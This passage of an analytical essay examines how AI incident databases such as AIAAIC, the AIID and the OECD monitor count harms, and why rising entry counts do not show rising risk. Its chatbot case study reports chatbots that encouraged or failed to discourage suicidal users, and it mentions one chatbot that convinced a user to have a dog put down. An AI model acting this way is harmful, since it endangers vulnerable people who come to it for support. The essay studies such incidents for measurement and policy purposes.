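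They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement that would arise by chance:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Suppose two annotators each mark the same ten harms as actual or potential, and disagree about two of them. Observed disagreement is 0.2. If they used each label ten times in total, two labels drawn at random from the twenty differ with probability (2 × 10 × 10) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.53. Alpha is then 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.53, or about 0.62.

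If the annotators again disagree about two harms, but have used "actual" 18 times and "potential" only twice, expected disagreement falls to (2 × 18 × 2) ÷ (20 × 19), or about 0.19, and alpha falls to about −0.06. They still agree on 80% of the harms, but that is no better than chance because almost every label is "actual". Percentage agreement can be similarly misleading for a list of 69 specific harms, most of which will be absent from any given incident. Annotators can agree about nearly all the absences and still disagree about which harms are present.

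The group's software calculated alpha for each incident, and Abercrombie and colleagues expected the average to rise towards 1 as the taxonomy improved. But they do not appear to have published an average, so readers can't tell how reliable the labels are. A high average would also have been hard to interpret, because the annotators had spent weeks discussing the definitions and, as they acknowledge, nobody outside the working group had tested the taxonomy. With only 39 incidents, some of the 69 harms probably came up too rarely for a meaningful test.

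The paper also says that the project took hundreds of hours of volunteer time and that this may not be sustainable. It presents the taxonomy as a first version and proposes letting the public help annotate the repository. This would spread the work but bring in people who had not taken part in those discussions. There seems to be no later version with published agreement figures.

Automation would save labour, but the OECD's experience suggests that software also has difficulty identifying the type of harm. According to the OECD's *Event Registry data*, which describes the monitor's method before November 2024, its model had an F1 score of 90% for detecting AI incidents in news text but only 57% for choosing among seven types of harm. F1 combines the share of the model's answers that were right with the share of true cases it found. The monitor now uses much more capable language models,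 so these scores are a poor guide to its present accuracy. They still suggest that a database can recognise incidents fairly well but classify their harms unreliably.

### Researchers who recode the entries

Many researchers read AIAAIC's entries and reclassify them rather than rely on its labels. Hadan and colleagues (2025) chose the repository for *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* because they considered it the largest and most up-to-date collection of its kind. They found that it included most of the incidents in the AIID and the OECD monitor, but thought its taxonomy and inconsistent terms limited how clearly it could document new harms.

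In September 2024 they downloaded 622 entries dated 2023 or 2024 and selected the 210 with a privacy or ethics label. After removing duplicates and adding new entries over the following weeks, they had 206, of which 202 passed their screening, so few entries with these labels were irrelevant.

The labels missed many relevant entries, however. Hadan and colleagues read 20 randomly chosen entries that had neither label and found that 12 fitted their definitions of a privacy or ethics incident. If the same proportion held across all the roughly 410 unlabelled entries, the study left out about 250 relevant ones, more than it included. Because the sample was small, the plausible range is about 150 to 330. The definitions were also broad, based on 12 privacy risks and 11 ethical principles, so AIAAIC's editors had not necessarily made mistakes by their own standards. Even so, filtering the spreadsheet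 by "privacy" is likely to greatly undercount privacy incidents.

The researchers used only the labelled entries because the 12 extra cases showed the same patterns as the rest. This reason is good enough for building a taxonomy but weaker support for the paper's percentages, because the unlabelled entries could contain the same kinds of incident in different proportions.

Two researchers then coded the 202 entries independently, in weekly batches, and met to resolve disagreements. They recorded the type of incident, its cause, who was responsible, who disclosed it and what followed. This supplied some of the information that Agarwal and Nene had found missing. They traced 69 incidents (34%) to the people using the systems, for example through deliberate abuse, and 25 (12%) to technical faults in the AI. The public spreadsheet had no field for causes, so these figures would be hard to get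 from it.

Recoding does not remove the disagreement about what an incident is. Hadan and colleagues counted 29 incidents in the training of AI systems, nearly all of which involved a company reusing data it had collected for another purpose. Many of these would not count as incidents under the AIID's guide. The researchers also included data breaches and sales of user data, although they stated that AI was not the direct cause. Recoding also cannot supply facts that no source reported. The researchers acknowledge that incidents inside companies and government bodies were missing or underrepresented in their results because these organisations disclose little.

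## Why the number of entries does not show how often harm occurs

Even if AIAAIC labelled every entry perfectly, the number of entries would still depend on three quantities at once:

entries ≈ exposure × harm rate × inclusion probability

Exposure is the amount of AI use in which harm could occur. The harm rate is the number of harms per unit of exposure, and the inclusion probability is the chance that a harm passes all six filters and becomes an entry. The relation is approximate because it treats each entry as one harm, while an entry can cover thousands of victims or none.

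An invented example shows how the three can move in different directions.

| | Uses | Harm rate | Harms | Share recorded | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10 million | 1 per 100,000 | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Year 2 | 30 million | 1 per 200,000 | 150 | 10% | 15 |
| Year 3 | 60 million | 1 per 1,000,000 | 60 | 40% | 24 |

From the first year to the second, the number of entries triples even though the harm rate per use halves, because exposure triples and the share of harms recorded doubles (3 × 0.5 × 2 = 3). Someone who saw only the last column might conclude that AI had become three times as dangerous. In the third year, the total number of harms falls by more than half, but the number of entries still rises because reporters and editors find a much larger share of them.

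To calculate how the harm rate changed, a researcher would have to divide the growth in entries by the growth in exposure to AI and by the growth in the probability that an incident is included. The repository has no field for exposure or for that probability.

### Stanford's 26-fold increase

The 2023 edition of Stanford University's AI Index, an annual statistical report on AI, used AIAAIC's counts as evidence of a trend. Its chapter *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) reported that the repository had 26 times as many new incidents and controversies in 2021 as in 2012. The count for 2021 was 260, so the count for 2012 must have been about ten.

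Ngo attributed the rise to wider use of AI and growing awareness of its misuse, and warned that older incidents might be underreported because tracking had since improved. In the relation above, these are changes in exposure and inclusion probability. Ngo did not claim that AI had become more harmful per use. The chart left out 2022 because submissions take a long time to vet, so the count for that year would have looked too low.

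The summary of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2023* (2023) made a stronger claim, listing the figure among its top ten takeaways under a heading that described incidents of AI misuse as "rapidly rising". It mentioned greater use and awareness, but not the possible underreporting of older incidents. "Misuse" also describes some entries poorly. One of Ngo's examples is a system that Intel was developing to detect students' emotions on Zoom. People feared it would invade privacy and misjudge students, but the example does not describe any student the system had harmed.

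The omitted warning matters here because AIAAIC started only in June 2019. Its editors could follow the events of 2021 as they happened, but had to look for those of 2012 at least six years later. They recorded only about ten events for 2012, so if they missed another ten, the true increase would be 13-fold. The recorded number could also have grown 26-fold without any rise in the harm rate, if exposure grew 6.5-fold and the probability of inclusion grew fourfold. Nobody has measured either factor for those years, so the figure is good evidence that AIAAIC recorded many more events for 2021 than for 2012, but weak evidence of a change in risk.

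In the next edition, *Responsible AI* (Reuel, 2024) took its counts from the AIID and mentioned AIAAIC only in a footnote, so anyone who combines figures from the two editions is mixing two databases. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) could also be mistaken for AIAAIC data because its title uses AIAAIC's phrase "incidents and controversies", but its data come from the AIID.

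The AIID's counts for past years also keep changing. The 2024 edition gave 123 incidents for 2023. Reuel (2025), in *Responsible AI*, reported 233 for 2024, an increase of 56.4%. That implies about 149 for 2023, roughly a fifth more than first published. Stanford HAI (2026), in *Responsible AI*, still prefers the AIID for its reliability and stable records, and reports 362 incidents for 2025.

Journalists also use these counts. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, then cited a 50% annual rise in AIID reports from 2022 to 2024. Booth also mentioned the widespread adoption of AI, but a reader would need a figure for adoption to know whether harm had grown faster or more slowly than adoption.

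### Estimating harm and exposure separately

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes a method for making this comparison, based on epidemiology. The analyst first writes a precise question that names who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period. The next step is to estimate total harm and total exposure in two periods. If the plausible range for any estimate spans more than a factor of 100, the analyst should abstain. Otherwise, the two trends lead to one of four labels:

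- Escalating: exposure and harm per exposure both rise.
- Mitigating: exposure rises, but harm per exposure falls.
- Concentrating: exposure falls, but harm per exposure rises.
- Receding: both fall.

The main case study examines conversations in which US users sought support from a chatbot about suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The researchers wanted to know in how many of these conversations the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. They took incident records from the AIID and the OECD monitor, not AIAAIC.

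No public source gives the exposure, meaning the number of US chatbot conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, so the researchers estimated it indirectly. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had such conversations. The researchers estimated that weekly US users of all chatbots rose from 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025, based on ChatGPT's user numbers, the American share of its users and its share of web traffic to chatbots. They applied the 0.15% to each month's estimate, which gave about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

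The harm estimate is based on OpenAI's ratings of its own models' replies. It assumes that 60% of replies were undesirable until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. This gives an estimated 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | 2025 relative to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching AIID incidents | 2 | 12 | 6 |
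| Matching OECD monitor records | 8 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Individual cases among the OECD records | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7 |
| Estimated relevant conversations | 4 million | 12 million | 3 |
| Harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 0.55 |

The raw matches rose six-fold and almost ten-fold while the estimated risk per conversation nearly halved. Dividing the matches by the millions of harmful conversations would not give the true probability that a harmful conversation is included, because most of the matches that concerned individuals involved suicide, physical self-harm or a lawsuit. But the gap between the number of matches and the number of harmful conversations fits the researchers' view that harmful replies rarely enter a database without physical harm.

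This case is labelled Mitigating, and how far to trust that label depends mainly on OpenAI's assessment of its own products, which the researchers extended to every other company's chatbots. The user numbers matter less because they affect harm and exposure equally, so they largely cancel out when the researchers divide one by the other. OpenAI's ratings came from "challenging" conversations, and its chatbots may have done better in ordinary ones. ChatGPT's share of use also fell from about 80% to about 60% over the two years, so any difference between companies matters more in 2025. Character.AI, where users talk to invented personas, is popular with teenagers, who are involved in most of the high-profile suicide cases. The estimate would not show whether its chatbots became more dangerous while ChatGPT improved.

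To allow for such errors, the researchers treated each harm estimate as uncertain by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5, and simulated many combinations. This gave a weight of 58.6% to Mitigating, 31.6% to Unclassifiable and 9.8% to Escalating. Under their formulas, exposure rose and harm per exposure fell in about 82% of simulations. The weight on Mitigating is lower than that because they move weight to Unclassifiable when the simulations disagree about a trend's direction. The uncertainty factors are rough judgements, so the decimal place is not meaningful. The improvement is more likely than not, but far from certain.

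The annual totals also do not show the estimated fall in weekly harm during 2025. The same inputs give about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). If the assumptions hold, weekly harm rose with the number of users until July 2025 and then fell to slightly below its starting level, although the total for 2025 was much higher than for 2024. The researchers acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within a period.

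### Whether the entries give a minimum

The databases provide little evidence about the trend, and their counts set a minimum only if every entry describes a separate, real harm of the kind in question. The researchers call their counts a hard lower bound because the true harm cannot be smaller than what people have already recorded, but many of the matches in their own case study do not meet that condition.

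A language model estimated that the 12 AIID matches for 2025 covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. Almost all came from two entries, one on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts and the other on an assessment of chatbot personas. Neither documents thousands of cases. Three more entries reported safety tests, in which the harmful replies went to testers rather than distressed users. Only six of the 12 concerned individual people. When the researchers removed duplicates and general stories about the problem from the 77 matches in the OECD monitor, three individual cases remained.

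The researchers defend treating the count as a lower bound by arguing that harms are underreported. If 4 million harmful conversations took place, a count of 77 is a safe minimum however many of the entries are duplicates. This argument is convincing for private and common harms, but much less so for rare and widely publicised ones. If newspapers cover nearly every death involving a self-driving car, a few duplicate or mistaken entries could push the count above the true number.

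AIAAIC also records issues and controversies, so a researcher who wanted a defensible minimum count of harm from it would have to choose one kind of harm and one period, and keep only the entries whose sources state that this harm occurred. They would then have to merge entries about the same event, including any overlap between an incident and a continuing issue, and check that AI played a real part. The final number might be much smaller than the repository's total, but it would be a minimum count of a specific harm in a specific period.

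Repeated harms cause the opposite error, an undercount. The AI Incident Database's editors proposed a category called "variants" to cope with the accelerating pace of incidents. A variant has the same causes and AI systems as a known incident, and similar harms. If the editors file a case as a variant, the number of incidents stays the same. That number is still a valid minimum, but its growth will slow even if harm continues at the same rate.

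Government staff interviewed by the researchers thought that even a minimum count of harms would help with risk assessments. It could, for example, justify an investigation if the number of confirmed deaths is already unacceptable. However, they could not use it to tell whether harm was becoming less frequent. In the invented example, the minimums of 5, 15 and 24 are all correct, but they keep rising while the actual number of harms goes from 100 to 150 and then falls to 60.

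### What 499 generative AI incidents can rank

Researchers also use entries to compare kinds of harm within the same period. This avoids the problem of changes over time, but each kind of harm still has its own exposure and inclusion probability. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* is a good test of such comparisons because it combines AIAAIC with the AIID and states its limits clearly. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues hand-selected the 499 incidents in which generative AI was at fault, then coded up to two harms and every contributing failure for each incident. Malicious use was the most common failure, with 198 incidents (40%), followed by problematic data collection, with 86. Most incidents harmed people who had not been using the system.

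The study aims to measure how common these harms are, but warns that its data are probably not representative in scope or frequency. Sensational and familiar subjects such as deepfake impersonations may be overreported. Companies have little reason to publish problems they find during development, and students and employees hide their unauthorised use of AI. Harms that build up without a single triggering event, such as a gradual loss of critical thinking, are unlikely to appear.

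These warnings apply to the study's main findings. Deepfakes, which account for much of the malicious use, are the study's own example of a subject that may be overreported. The finding that bystanders suffer most could partly reflect what journalists can see, because users' private conversations rarely become news. The researchers accept that cumulative harms such as psychological dependence may fall mainly on users and shift the balance of harm towards them.

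The researchers contrast their results with an earlier analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that most harms were non-malicious and fell on the person using the system. They attribute the difference to generative AI. This is plausible, since a fraudster can do more with a voice generator than with a credit-scoring model. But the earlier study used language models to classify its incidents, and the press may be quicker to report a deepfake than an older system's mistake, so neither dataset can show whether generative AI explains the difference.

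Some of the coded harms may not have happened. When a source did not make clear whether anyone was harmed, the researchers imagined the worst case. In one incident a chatbot convinced its user to have a dog put down, and they coded it as if the decision was wrong and the user suffered significantly. This is reasonable when building a list of possible harms, but the 499 incidents would need recoding before they could serve as a minimum count of actual harm. The preprint said that use-related issues "caused" most of the incidents, but the published paper says only that the two are associated.

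### Surveys, company data and mandatory reports

Surveys can reach people whose experiences never become news, and can estimate how likely a harm is to be recorded by asking victims whether they complained to anyone. *A pragmatic classification framework* cites research that found about 4.8% of victims of mass-market consumer fraud in the US complained to a government body or the Better Business Bureau. In 2025, the FBI received about 62,000 complaints about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud that it associates with AI-generated media. If victims of this fraud complained at a similar rate, there would be around 1.24 million of them. But the surveys date from 2005 to 2017, and nobody knows how many of these scams used AI, so the paper leaves the trend in deepfake investment scams unclassified.

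A survey can also show a different trend from a database. In a survey of business leaders that the AI Index ran with the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025, according to Stanford HAI, while the AIID's annual count rose by 55% between those years. However, among the organisations that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The survey measures what businesses notice internally, which could easily differ from what newspapers report.

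Companies hold the most useful data because they can count both conversations and failures, but they choose what to publish. As of May 2026, Google had released no figure for Gemini comparable to OpenAI's 0.15%.

Mandatory reports remove much of that choice. The US road safety regulator requires companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems if they meet certain conditions, such as an airbag opening or a vehicle needing a tow. The same paper counts 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025. Estimated distance driven rose faster, from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 crashes per million miles. The reports include duplicates when several companies report one crash, and most concern property damage rather than injury. The mileage estimate is based partly on announcements by the company Waymo. Even so, this is better evidence than the chatbot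 case that a count can nearly double while the technology becomes safer per use. The crash counts do not depend on press interest or on a company's rating of its own replies.

CSET's *Explainer for “An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting”* defends its hybrid system because mandatory, voluntary and citizen reporting (AIAAIC belongs to the last category) each have gaps when used alone. In US healthcare, for example, relying on voluntary reporting led to missing incidents and data that researchers could not compare. CSET also wants a standard classification and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. These measures would make the inclusion of incidents more likely and more consistent, but the explainer does not propose collecting usage figures, so people's exposure to AI systems would remain unknown.

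*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) studied nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. It treats the threshold for mandatory reports and the handling of near misses as choices that suit some settings better than others. Lowering the threshold would immediately increase the number of reports, so analysts would need to avoid comparing totals from before and after the change.

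Existing laws are much narrower than CSET's proposal. The EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems and general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, but its definition of a serious incident leaves out many harms, and it doesn't require anyone to combine the reports. California's law on frontier AI covers a few developers and only catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control. New York's law, which takes effect in 2027, is similarly narrow. Neither state requires public disclosure, and neither law would cover the confused Snapchat users or the loan applicants disadvantaged by their postcodes. *A pragmatic classification framework* found no other jurisdiction with mandatory AI-specific reporting as of May 2026, although CSET's 2024 review had also listed China, Brazil and Canada as having enacted or proposed such rules.
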